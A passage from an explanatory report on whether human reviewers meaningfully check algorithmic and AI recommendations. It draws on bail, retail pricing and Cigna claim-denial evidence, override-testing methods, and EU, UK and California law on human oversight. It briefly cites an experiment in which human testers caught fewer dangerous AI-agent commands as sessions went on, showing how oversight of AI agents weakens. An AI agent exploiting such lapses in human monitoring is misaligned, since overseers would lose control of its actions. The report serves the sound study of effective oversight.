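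*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) reviews later experiments, which gave mixed results. People accepted an algorithm more readily if they could make small changes to its output, and resisted it more when the task was subjective or the outcome uncertain. In other experiments, they preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's, sometimes even when the advice was wrong. A company therefore can't assume that its reviewers will be biased in favor of an algorithm's recommendations or against them.

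It is also hard to tell whether reviewers accept recommendations out of trust or boredom. The software testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. A long run of safe requests may have made them trust the agent, but boredom would have had the same effect.

### Who takes the blame

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied a change in Kentucky's bail system that gave judges recommendations based on risk levels they could already see. The judges took a few minutes by phone to decide whether a defendant had to post money to leave jail. A court officer had scored the defendant from 0 to 24 with a checklist, mostly about criminal history, and could tell the judge whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law kept the scoring the same but added a recommendation not to require money if the risk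 was low or moderate. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

Before the law recommended lenient bail (bail without money) for low- and moderate-risk defendants, judges set it for 31% of them. The recommendation raised this share by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation.

Albright then looked at defendants who scored close to 14, where high risk begins. Before the law changed, those just below that line were 6.5 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. Afterward, the gap was 12.7 points. The increase of 6.2 points is about 40% of the 16% rate of lenient bail for defendants who scored 14.

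Some of those 6.2 points may not come from the recommendation, because the law also made judges consider the risk level, which they had previously used in only about 80% of cases. If the risk level explained all of the earlier 6.5-point gap, its full effect would be about 8.1 points (6.5 ÷ 0.8), and extending it to the remaining 20% of cases would add 1.6 points. That would leave 4.6 points for the recommendation, or 29% of the 16% rate. Albright estimates that the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases.

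Albright argues that the recommendation affected judges' decisions by shifting blame. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can point out that the legislature recommended the release. If the recommendation had worked only by informing judges, it should have had almost no effect. The strongest evidence that it did more than inform them comes from people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges could see that these defendants were low-risk, yet lenient bail for them still rose by about 15 points.

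The evidence for blame in particular is weaker. It is a model that fits the results and some anecdotes, such as New York judges who told the court that the law forced them to release people. Kentucky's judges may instead have taken the recommendation as a sign of what the legislature wanted, or found it easier not to give a reason. In a summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Albright writes more cautiously that recommendations may change "the cost of certain decisions".

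If any of these explanations is right, the wording a company puts on a reviewer's screen matters. A loan officer who sees "9% probability of default" may decide differently from one who sees "refuse", even though the bank's 8% cut-off makes them the same recommendation.

### A recommendation as a costly default

In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a reviewer who chooses between a safe option, such as refusing a loan, and a risky one, such as granting it. She treats the recommendation as a default, and a mistake is worse for her if she made it by departing from that default.

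Let *G* be the profit the bank forgoes by refusing a firm that would have repaid, *D* its loss on a default, and *p* the manager's estimate of the probability of default after she has seen both the file and the recommendation. As before, lending pays on average when *p* is below

*G* / (*G* + *D*).

With the bank's figures of £3,000 and £27,000, this is 10%. Now suppose the system recommends refusal, and a default on a loan granted against its advice costs the manager an extra *B* in blame. She will lend only when *p* is below

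*G* / (*G* + *D* + *B*).

If being blamed for a default feels as bad to the reviewer as losing another £30,000, the default risk at which she refuses a loan falls to 5%. She will then refuse a firm that she thinks has a 7% chance of default, although lending to it would earn the bank £900 on average. Her decision won't reflect anything valuable she may know about that firm.

The model also allows for a penalty for the opposite mistake, refusing a loan that the system recommended approving and the firm would have repaid. An extra £3,000 penalty for this mistake would raise the reviewer's threshold to 18%, so she would approve some loans that she expected to lose money. But this penalty is unlikely to matter much in lending, because wrongful refusals, unlike defaults, usually go unseen. Fear of blame will mostly make reviewers less willing to overturn a recommendation to refuse.

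The most direct remedy is to reduce *B*. The bank can do this by judging the manager's decisions by what she knew at the time, and by investigating defaults in the same way whether or not she followed the system. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest changing the recommendations instead. The system could recommend less often the option that people are afraid to overrule, or give no recommendation when it is unsure. The manager would then have less information from the system, but she would be free to use her own.

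An experiment by McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), reported in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, gives some support to designing recommendations around how people respond. Participants made 25 hiring decisions about hypothetical applicants with help from one of several algorithms. The best design was based on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are uncertain. Its users did better than people without help and better than any of the algorithms alone. Because the applicants weren't real, however, participants had much less to fear from a mistake than a manager does.

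### What Zara's managers saw on their screens

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied the Spanish fashion retailer Zara, where blame is a less obvious explanation for why managers overrode recommendations. A tool recommended weekly clearance prices to maximise revenue, and each country's manager could override them. Zara paid these managers in proportion to revenue, and a 2008 pilot had increased clearance revenue by 5.8%, so it expected them to follow the tool willingly. In the winter 2010 sale, however, managers followed 61.0% of recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and only 46.4% in franchise countries.

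Most of the overrides lowered the price further. Before the tool arrived, managers' rule of thumb was to cut a price if the stock wouldn't sell out by the end of the sale. The price that brings in the most revenue can leave some clothes unsold, but the tool's screen still displayed stock and speed of sales prominently. For each extra week the stock would take to run out, managers were about 0.9 percentage points more likely to override in countries with Zara's own stores, and slightly more in franchise countries.

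In summer 2011 Zara began to show managers on screen the revenue measure that the tool was maximising, on a scale from 0 to 100. This had no significant effect. In summer 2012 it added the manager's own score for the same week of the previous year, which raised the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed by about 9.5 percentage points. A score of 55 means little to a manager until she learns that she had 60 a year ago.

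The effect was largest among the franchise managers who had followed the tool least, whose adherence rose by 15 points, while adherence fell by about 5 points among those who had followed it most. Zara changed every manager's screen at the same time, so Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca used managers of Zara's own stores as the comparison group. Those managers had helped to improve the tool, which makes the comparison less reliable than a randomised one. Greater adherence is good only if the tool's prices are better, and the study doesn't measure whether individual overrides raised or lowered revenue.

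Each additional price category, which added to the workload, made managers of Zara's own stores 2.6 percentage points more likely to override the recommendation but franchise managers 1.5 points less likely. Busy people probably do whatever is easiest for them, which may be following an old habit or accepting the recommendation. Agreement with the tool therefore isn't a reliable sign that a manager had time to think.

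### Why a short trial can mislead

A company that tries out a system for two weeks learns how people respond to it while it is new. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they use it.

A simple trial of a recommendation system mixes together several effects. Suppose loan officers judge 74 of every 100 applications correctly without the system. When they first use it, they get 80 right, so the immediate effect is a gain of 6. After six months of use, they get only 71 right because they have stopped reading the files. This drop of 9 is the habituation effect. The overall effect is the sum of the two, a loss of 3, even though a trial in the first week would have shown a gain.

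The bank should also find out how well officers decide when the system is unavailable. If officers who have used it for six months get 70 right without it, that is 4 fewer than officers who never had it. Wang and Baiocchi call this difference the skilling effect. It matters for override rights because a reviewer who can no longer make the decision herself is less able to notice when the system is wrong.

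Many trials show each person the recommendation in some randomly chosen cases and hide it in others. The comparison is biased if habits carry over between cases, because a loan officer who has learned to rely on the system may do worse in the cases without it. Wang and Baiocchi's design assigns some people to always have the system, some never to have it, and others to start or stop using it at different dates. A bank could assign its loan officers this way during a gradual launch.

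Behaviour can also improve if reviewers learn when to trust the system. Early mistakes can instead make them ignore good advice later. Wang and Baiocchi compare trial designs using simulations, so they don't establish which of these changes is most common in practice. They also assume that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial, so a company that updates its system every few months would need to repeat the measurements.

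### Cigna's claim reviews

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, faces lawsuits alleging that its doctors approved denials without really reviewing them. The process, called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), compares the code for a test or treatment with the code for the patient's diagnosis. If the codes don't match under Cigna's coverage policy, a company doctor can sign off on a denial on medical grounds.

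*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied roughly 60,000 in a month. Former employees told the reporters that the doctors did not see patients' records, and one former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit."

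Cigna disputes this account. Cigna (2023) described PxDx as software that speeds up payment for common, relatively low-cost procedures after treatment, and said it was neither AI nor an algorithm. Cigna says 94% of the claims under this review are paid automatically and the denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides summarised their arguments, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and could reverse a denial on appeal.

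Even an accurate average wouldn't show whether doctors reviewed the claims properly, because a doctor who studies a policy for a minute and then signs 50 identical denials also averages 1.2 seconds. If the policy excludes a test for a certain diagnosis, the codes may leave nothing else to judge. But then the doctor adds almost nothing, and the denial is in effect automated even though a doctor signed it. A doctor is most useful for noticing what the codes leave out, which requires the patient's record. Cigna refused to pay for one patient's $350 vitamin D test as not "medically necessary", although the article says the patient had the test because of persistent bone pain and it confirmed a deficiency.

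Patients sued Cigna in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. The court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed the claim that the patients' plans entitled them to the payments. It allowed some patients to pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duty to act in members' interests and had broken California's unfair competition law. Courthouse News quotes the judge's objection to a process in which "a medical director pushes the button". A judge assumes that the allegations are true when deciding a motion to dismiss, so the order was not a finding about what Cigna's doctors did.

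By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents in the case, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed that the patients' lawyers apply by October 29 to represent everyone affected, with the last written argument on that question due in March 2027. The court's existing schedule set the trial for November 30, 2027. Healthcare Dive reports that a parallel suit in Connecticut, which Cigna has called baseless, seeks to cover patients nationwide.

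### Testing whether review is real

A company can test whether its reviewers are actually evaluating recommendations without waiting for a lawsuit. Each of the tests below can give a misleading result on its own, so a company should use several.

| Test | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | Reviewers approve most of them | The planted errors were unrealistically subtle |
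| Blind second review | The second reviewer often disagrees | The cases are close calls |
| Time per case | Decisions take less time than reading the evidence | Many cases are identical |
| Access to evidence | Reviewers rarely open the file | The summary contains everything relevant |
| Treatment of dissent | Overriding takes longer or harms careers | Overrides carry more risk and need a second check |

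Seeded errors, the planted mistakes described earlier, should include wrong refusals as well as wrong approvals, because a reviewer may catch one kind and miss the other. They should also appear late in a shift and months after launch, when attention is likely to be lowest. A few are enough to identify a reviewer who approves everything, but not to rank reviewers. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%. If she catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to roughly 50% to 70%.

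In a blind second review, another qualified person decides a random sample of cases without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. Careful people disagree even without a recommendation, so the company also needs to know how often two blind reviewers disagree. Suppose they disagree in 6% of cases, but a blind reviewer and one who saw the recommendation disagree in 15%. The extra 9 percentage points suggest that the recommendation is influencing decisions. Someone still has to examine the cases where the reviewers disagreed, since the recommendation may have improved the decisions.

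The company can measure this influence more directly by using past cases, where no customer is at risk. McLaughlin and Spiess distinguish people who ignore a recommendation from those who comply with it and those who defy it. To tell them apart, the company has to vary the recommendation. Suppose it shows the same loan applications to randomly chosen groups of officers, with a different recommendation for each group. The officers refuse 25% of the applications when the recommendation is to lend, 40% when there is no recommendation and 75% when it is to refuse. Changing the recommendation from lending to refusal then changes the decision in at least half of the cases, even if the officers believe they decide independently.

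Records of how long reviewers spend on each case and which files they open are easier to collect. The spread of times is more useful than the average, because a reviewer who is paying attention should spend longer on difficult cases. If opening an invoice and checking it against the order takes at least 40 seconds, a three-second approval can't have included that check. But once reviewers know that the company counts the files they open, they can open files without reading them.

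A company can start checking whether it penalises dissent by comparing the steps needed to approve a recommendation with those needed to override it. If approval takes one click while an override takes a form, a second signature and a call from the sales department, reviewers will override less often than they think they should. Targets can have the same effect, since a reviewer who has to clear 60 cases a day falls behind whenever she investigates one. The company should also compare what happened to reviewers after losses that followed an override with what happened after similar losses that followed an approval. If only those who overrode the system had to explain themselves, other reviewers will have noticed that approving is safer for them.

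### Why the override rate proves little

Counting overrides can't replace these tests. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and four reviewers each handle 1,000.

| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors corrected | Correct recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads each case carefully | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Overrides 2% at random to look diligent | 20 | Fewer than 1 | Nearly 20 |
| Distrusts the system | 300 | 18 | 282 |
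| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The careful reviewer and the one who picks at random have the same override rate. The reviewer who distrusts the system has a rate 15 times higher but corrects no more errors than the careful one. An override rate near zero could come from someone who approves everything or from a careful person reviewing a system that is almost never wrong.

A high override rate doesn't prove that reviewers decide independently either. After Kentucky law began recommending lenient bail in low- and moderate-risk cases, judges still departed from the recommendation in somewhat over half of them, even though it had changed many of their decisions. Acceptance doesn't prove that a recommendation had any influence, because, as Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca point out, a Zara manager who accepts a price may have been persuaded or may already have had that price in mind.

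The override rate is still useful as a prompt to investigate. If it falls from 4% to 1% in a month when nobody has changed the system, the company should plant errors in the recommendations and find out why. Setting a target for the rate would spoil even this use, because reviewers could meet the target by rejecting recommendations they would otherwise accept.

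## What the law requires of a human reviewer

The lawsuits against Cigna raise the question of whether a doctor who only clicks "submit" has reviewed a claim. Newer laws raise a similar question for many companies that use AI in important decisions about people. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of certain systems, so a company that uses one without a capable reviewer breaks the law. Data protection rules in the EU, the UK and California instead give people extra rights when no person was properly involved in a decision. A company can avoid those rights by having a capable reviewer, or by appearing to have one.

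### Providers build the controls and deployers choose the people

Under the AI Act, a provider develops an AI system or has someone develop it, and a deployer uses it. *Article 14* and *Article 26*, which the European Commission publishes online, contain the main provisions on reviewers. Both apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" and bring the system to a safe stop. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both.

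Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this sentence, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* confirms. The supplier of a lending system might therefore have to include a button that changes a refusal to an approval, while the bank decides who may use it. If the bank gives nobody permission, the supplier has met its obligation but the bank has not. An officer who has permission but must review 60 cases a day arguably lacks the necessary support.

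Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. A person doesn't have to look at every decision either, because Article 14 requires only oversight that suits the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), says in a non-binding guide that the ability to intervene in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable. A bank could probably comply by having a person on the loop, as long as she can step in.

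Technical standards may eventually make these duties more precise, and the law will presume that a system built to them complies. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The standard on human oversight was still in development.

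Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when they follow the instructions, they must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities. They must inform people that a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, and keep its logs for at least six months. That minimum could be too short for an employer. If a rejected applicant applies again a year later and the old score counts against her, it may be impossible to trace how the system produced that score.

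Article 14 covers reversing an output, but that may not undo the output's effects. If another tenant has taken the shop by the time the bank changes the bakery's refusal to an approval, the baker has still lost the shop, and neither article requires the bank to compensate the baker.

### Two people for remote biometric identification

The AI Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm it. If a football club used face recognition to find banned supporters, two trained people would each have to confirm a match before stewards turned anyone away.

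The word "separately" matters because a second check catches fewer errors if one checker follows the other. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 1%. If one always agrees with the other, the rate stays at 10%. The true rate would probably fall in between, since two careful people can misjudge the same blurred photograph. Requiring two confirmations also means the club will miss more of the supporters it has banned. If each checker recognises 95% of true matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only about 90%.

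The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exception can therefore cover cases where a false match leads to an arrest.

### Why adding a reviewer doesn't change the class

An AI system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because Annex III of the Act lists its intended purpose. The list includes recruiting staff, assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for their life or health insurance. The list does not include paying suppliers' invoices or setting the price of a coat, so a company that automates those tasks has no duties under Articles 14 and 26.

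Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, a company can't take a listed system out of the high-risk class by having a person approve every recommendation. Human involvement "has no effect on the classification" because the class depends on what the provider intends the system to do. The provider can still claim an exemption if, for example, the system performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person's assessment. How people will use the system can help to prove that an exemption applies. But Data Protection Report, a legal blog, notes that these exemptions are narrow and that a system which profiles people can't have one. Nearly all systems for scoring individuals' credit should therefore be ineligible.

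The Commission's approach makes sense. If a reviewer's presence took a system out of the high-risk class, the company would no longer have to train her or give her authority. Companies could then avoid the law by hiring someone to approve recommendations without checking them.

Under the draft, the European Commission would also classify linked systems, including AI agents, as one system if together they influence a decision. A bank therefore couldn't treat an agent that fetches an applicant's account history as a harmless preparatory tool if the number of months it fetches affects the score.

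The bakery's loan might still fall outside the list. If the bakery is a company, a system intended to score only companies isn't high-risk, even if the bank also assesses the owner because she is backing the loan. If the baker is a sole trader, she counts as an individual under the draft, but one of its examples excludes a system that scores an unincorporated business using only business data. The answer may therefore depend on whether the system uses data about her personal finances.

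The European Commission also leaves out systems that check health insurance claims, because the entry on insurance covers assessing and pricing risk rather than paying claims. A private insurer in Europe could probably use AI to run a process like Cigna's without having to meet Articles 14 and 26.

These guidelines won't be binding even when final, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* reports that the European Commission extended its consultation to July 23 and promised a final version by the end of 2026. The final version does not appear to have come out by early December. The Commission also plans separate guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers, which should matter more to reviewers.

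### When the duties begin

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. The dates were moved partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

A high-risk system that is on the market or in use before the relevant date is exempt from the Act unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless, but private companies' systems have no such deadline. A bank that starts using a credit-scoring system in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without a duty under Article 26 to give anyone authority over it. A significant redesign would end the exemption, so the bank would have a reason to put off improving the system.

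### Rules that depend on whether a decision is automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the result. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make automated contract decisions easier, but kept the word "solely".

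A company can't avoid Article 22 by adding a token reviewer. In 2018 guidelines, Europe's data protection authorities said the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

The Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score to a lender, which refused the applicant a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only provided information and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA could have avoided Article 22 because it didn't decide on the loan, and the lender because it hadn't calculated the score.

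According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost all consumer loan applications. A high rate of agreement is useful but imperfect evidence that a lender relies on the score, since a careful lender may also agree with an accurate score nearly every time. The ruling also concerned a lender that used a separate company's score. The same reasoning may apply to a bank that calculates its own scores, but the Court didn't decide that.

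The UK has replaced its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The new rules have been fully in force since February 5, 2026. Companies can now automate most significant decisions, although limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

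The law doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations about which cases qualify. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, advises that review should be timely, competent and more than a token gesture. The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them, so a reviewer who could reject decisions but never did would be enough to pass the test.

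California's privacy regulator has written the most detailed test of human involvement. Its rules apply to technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making in matters such as lending, housing and jobs. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to "make or change the decision". The regulations took effect on January 1, 2026, but companies have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. Companies covered by that part must give notice before using the technology, explain its use on request and usually let people opt out. They can often avoid offering the opt-out by letting people appeal to a reviewer who can overturn the decision.

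Colorado tried a broader approach in its AI Act of 2024, which required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems and to offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026, then replaced the law in May 2026 with a narrower one on automated decisions, due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care but keeps a form of human review for people who receive an adverse decision.

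### One refusal and three reviewers

Suppose the baker is a sole trader and the bank's score uses her personal payment history, so that each of these laws could cover her if she lived where it applies. A trainee with no power to do anything else could sign her refusal without opening the file. A loan officer could read the file and refer the case to the regional credit manager, but not grant the loan. Or the manager could read the file and grant the loan herself. The table gives the likely result under each test, assuming the rules apply.

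| Test | Trainee, who only clicks | Loan officer, who can refer | Regional manager, who can grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: is the system high-risk? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act: is the oversight adequate? | No | Perhaps, if the manager deals with referrals in time | Yes, with training and support |
| GDPR: is the decision solely automated? | Yes | Probably, unless she refers it | No, unless she mostly follows the score |
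| UK: is there meaningful human involvement? | No | Unclear | Yes, if she considers the case |
| California: is there human involvement? | No | No, unless she refers it | Yes, if she understands the score and weighs other information |

The loan officer is the hardest to classify. If she refers the bakery's case, the manager considers it and can grant the loan. If she doesn't, nobody with the power to grant the loan has looked at the file. The same procedure can therefore produce both human and automated decisions, and the bank has to record which is which so it can tell applicants about their rights. The bank could argue that reading a file and choosing not to refer it is a real judgement. That argument is stronger in the UK, where the test is involvement, than in California, where the reviewer needs authority to change the decision.

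The manager's authority isn't enough either if she never uses it. If she upholds 200 refusals in an hour, she is no more meaningfully involved than the trainee. A regulator would need evidence of what she does, and a bank that has tested her with planted errors can provide some.

The consequences of failing a test also differ. Once the AI Act's duties apply, a bank that relies on the trainee for oversight will be in breach. In the UK, using the trainee isn't a breach by itself, but the bank must then offer the baker the safeguards for automated decisions, including a legal right to ask for human intervention. She may even be better off than a baker whom the manager refused, because a careful review at the start can remove that right. The bank can avoid this odd result by letting everyone it refuses ask for reconsideration by someone who can grant the loan.

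### Can reviewers do what the law asks?

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks laws like these often demand something people can't do. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that the evidence doesn't support relying on human overseers. He also argued that such policies can legitimise flawed systems. An agency can defend a doubtful algorithm by pointing to the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes, and then blame that person for missing one.

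Like the governments Green wrote about, the hypothetical bank launched a system with a known flaw because its loan officers were supposed to catch the errors. Without those officers, the bank would have had to fix the system or accept twice as many wrongful refusals. The officers made the launch look safer, although nobody had tested how many errors they would catch.

Much of the evidence on human review supports Green's argument. Most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm they overrode, and Anthropic's testers refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. But merchants at the spare-parts chain improved on its algorithm, so people can sometimes do the job. The evidence justifies requiring a company to prove that its own reviewers can do it.

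Green proposes something similar for governments. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would review the case before the agency could go ahead. A company has no obvious equivalent of public review, but it can test its reviewers before launch and delay the system if they miss too much.

Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't clearly require such a test. It requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but a person can know about a bias and still be unable to resist it. Article 27 comes closer by requiring certain deployers, including lenders that score individuals, to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights and describe their human oversight before using it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is collecting comments on a draft template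 until January 15, 2027, and that the duty will apply from December 2, 2027. The assessment would be more useful if deployers had to report what share of planted errors their reviewers caught.

Human review has purposes besides catching errors. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue for a right to challenge automated decisions, partly because people should be able to take part in decisions that affect them. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Kaminski and Nicholson Price add that a person may also be there to justify a decision or take responsibility for it. A company that judges a reviewer only by accuracy may overlook these roles. The trainee can't fill them because she has no power to decide differently.

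A right to contest a decision can also make the reviewer more accurate. The loan officer who signed the bakery's refusal had little information beyond the file. If the baker complains, the complaints handler can learn about the roadworks, which is information the system lacked. Green's criticism applies mainly to people who monitor a system's output, so it is weaker against someone who hears an appeal with new evidence.

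However, a complaint directly helps only the firm that makes it. The bank expected its officers to miss 20 wrongful refusals in every 1,000 applications. If one in ten of those firms complains and the handler corrects every case, 18 wrongful refusals remain. But the two complaints can help the other 18 firms if the handler records why she reversed the refusals and the bank searches its files for other refused firms with the same gap in trading.

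## How reasons for overrides can change decision rules

The complaints handler's finding about the roadworks can also help future applicants, but only if the bank changes the rule that led it to refuse the bakery's application.

### What to record

Suppose a regional credit manager at the same bank lends £25,000 to a campsite after the system recommended refusing the loan. A useful record of this override has seven parts.

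| Part | Entry for the campsite | Why the bank needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Refuse, with an 11% probability of default | To know what the manager replaced |
| System version | Version 3.2, with an 8% cut-off | To separate flaws it has fixed from those that remain |
| Evidence seen | Last year's accounts and four years of bank statements | To check whether the manager knew more than the system |
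| Replacement decision | Lend £25,000 | To compare the two decisions |
| Reason code | Seasonal income | To find similar cases |
| Free text | "Closed November to February every year, summers steady" | To learn what the code leaves out |
| Later outcome | No missed payments after 12 months | To test the decision |

A reason code is a standard category that a reviewer selects to explain an override. The bank should save a copy of the evidence as the manager saw it. If it saves only a link to the customer's file, anyone who checks the override a year later will see newer accounts and may blame the manager for missing facts that didn't exist yet.

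The outcome field also needs an "unknown" option. When the loan officer refused the joinery a loan, for example, the bank could not find out whether the joinery would have repaid it, and recording such cases as "no default" would make every refusal look like a success.

### Five causes of an override

An override can have at least five causes, and each needs a different response.

| Cause | Example | Response |
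|---|---|---|
| Missing data | The officer knows that the joinery's main customer is insolvent | Give the system the data, if that is worth the cost |
| Wrong rule | The score counts every gap in trading as a bad sign | Correct the rule and look for other firms it affected |
| Legitimate exception | A merger makes one firm's accounts cover only nine months | Allow the override and leave the rule alone |
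| Policy disagreement | A manager thinks the 8% cut-off is too strict for old customers | Ask the credit committee to decide |
| Reviewer error | A manager reads quarterly takings as monthly takings | Correct the decision, and the screen if others make the same mistake |

The bakery's refusal had two of these causes, a wrong rule and missing data, so the bank also has to add a question to its application form to fix the rule.

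Somebody other than the reviewer should decide which cause applies. The manager knows that the campsite closes every winter, but she may not know whether the system already had that information, and few people would give their own mistake as the reason for an override. An analyst can add what the manager knows to the application and run the system again. If the recommendation changes, the system was missing data. If it stays the same, a second reviewer can decide the case from the same evidence without seeing the first decision. If the two reviewers disagree, the analyst should ask each to estimate the risk. Similar estimates suggest that they disagree about policy, while very different ones suggest that somebody has made an error.

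If the second reviewer agrees with the override, the rule may be wrong or the case may be a rare exception. The analyst can search for similar cases to find out which. A rule for mergers isn't worth writing if the bank sees only one merged firm a year.

### What doctors' reasons are worth

Prescribing software often asks doctors why they are overriding a warning, so hospitals have studied the recorded reasons closely. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), Slight, Seger and colleagues compared the reasons with patients' records at primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Over three years, the software produced 24,849 drug interaction warnings, and prescribers overrode 60% of them. The researchers examined 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode warnings most often, so the results probably don't describe the average prescriber.

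Of these overrides, 68% were judged appropriate. But in 121 of the appropriate overrides, the prescriber had selected "will monitor as recommended", and the records showed monitoring in only 43. Prescribers who said they would adjust the dose did so in 21 of 35 cases. With both codes, the prescriber promises a later action, so a hospital can automatically check for the test or the new dose.

Slight and colleagues found a possible reason in the patient's notes for 70 of the 80 overrides where prescribers chose "other" without adding any text. The prescribers may have had good reasons that they didn't type.

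Reasons were even less informative in two Saudi hospitals, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. Users selected no reason for 38% of overrides. For another 43% they selected "physician approved override", which gives no reason for the approval. They typed an explanation for less than 0.5%, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC".

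A menu of override reasons can also hide disagreement. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers an alert that recommended treatment for high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Users overrode it 742 times, and in 650 of those cases they selected a plan to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Only the 98 free-text comments showed that some users disagreed with the recommendation, believed the patient couldn't tolerate the drug or thought another doctor should decide. A hospital that counted only the menu selections would have concluded that its doctors mostly needed more time.

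The menu therefore has to suit the decision. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviews 23 studies, in which the common reasons differed between warnings about allergies, interactions and doses. FICO, the company behind the best-known US credit score, advises lenders in *Model Management Best Practices* to eliminate vague codes such as "general" or "miscellaneous". Removing them entirely could backfire, because a reviewer whose reason isn't listed will pick a false one. A reviewer who fears blame may also pick whichever code attracts the fewest questions. The bank could keep "other", ask for a written explanation only when reviewers choose it, and phone a few reviewers each week to discuss their reasons in full. If many of them give the same explanation, it should become a new code.

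### What bank supervisors look for

Lenders distinguish two kinds of override. In a high-side override, the lender refuses an applicant whose score passes, as the officer did with the joinery. In a low-side override, it accepts one whose score fails, as the manager did with the campsite.

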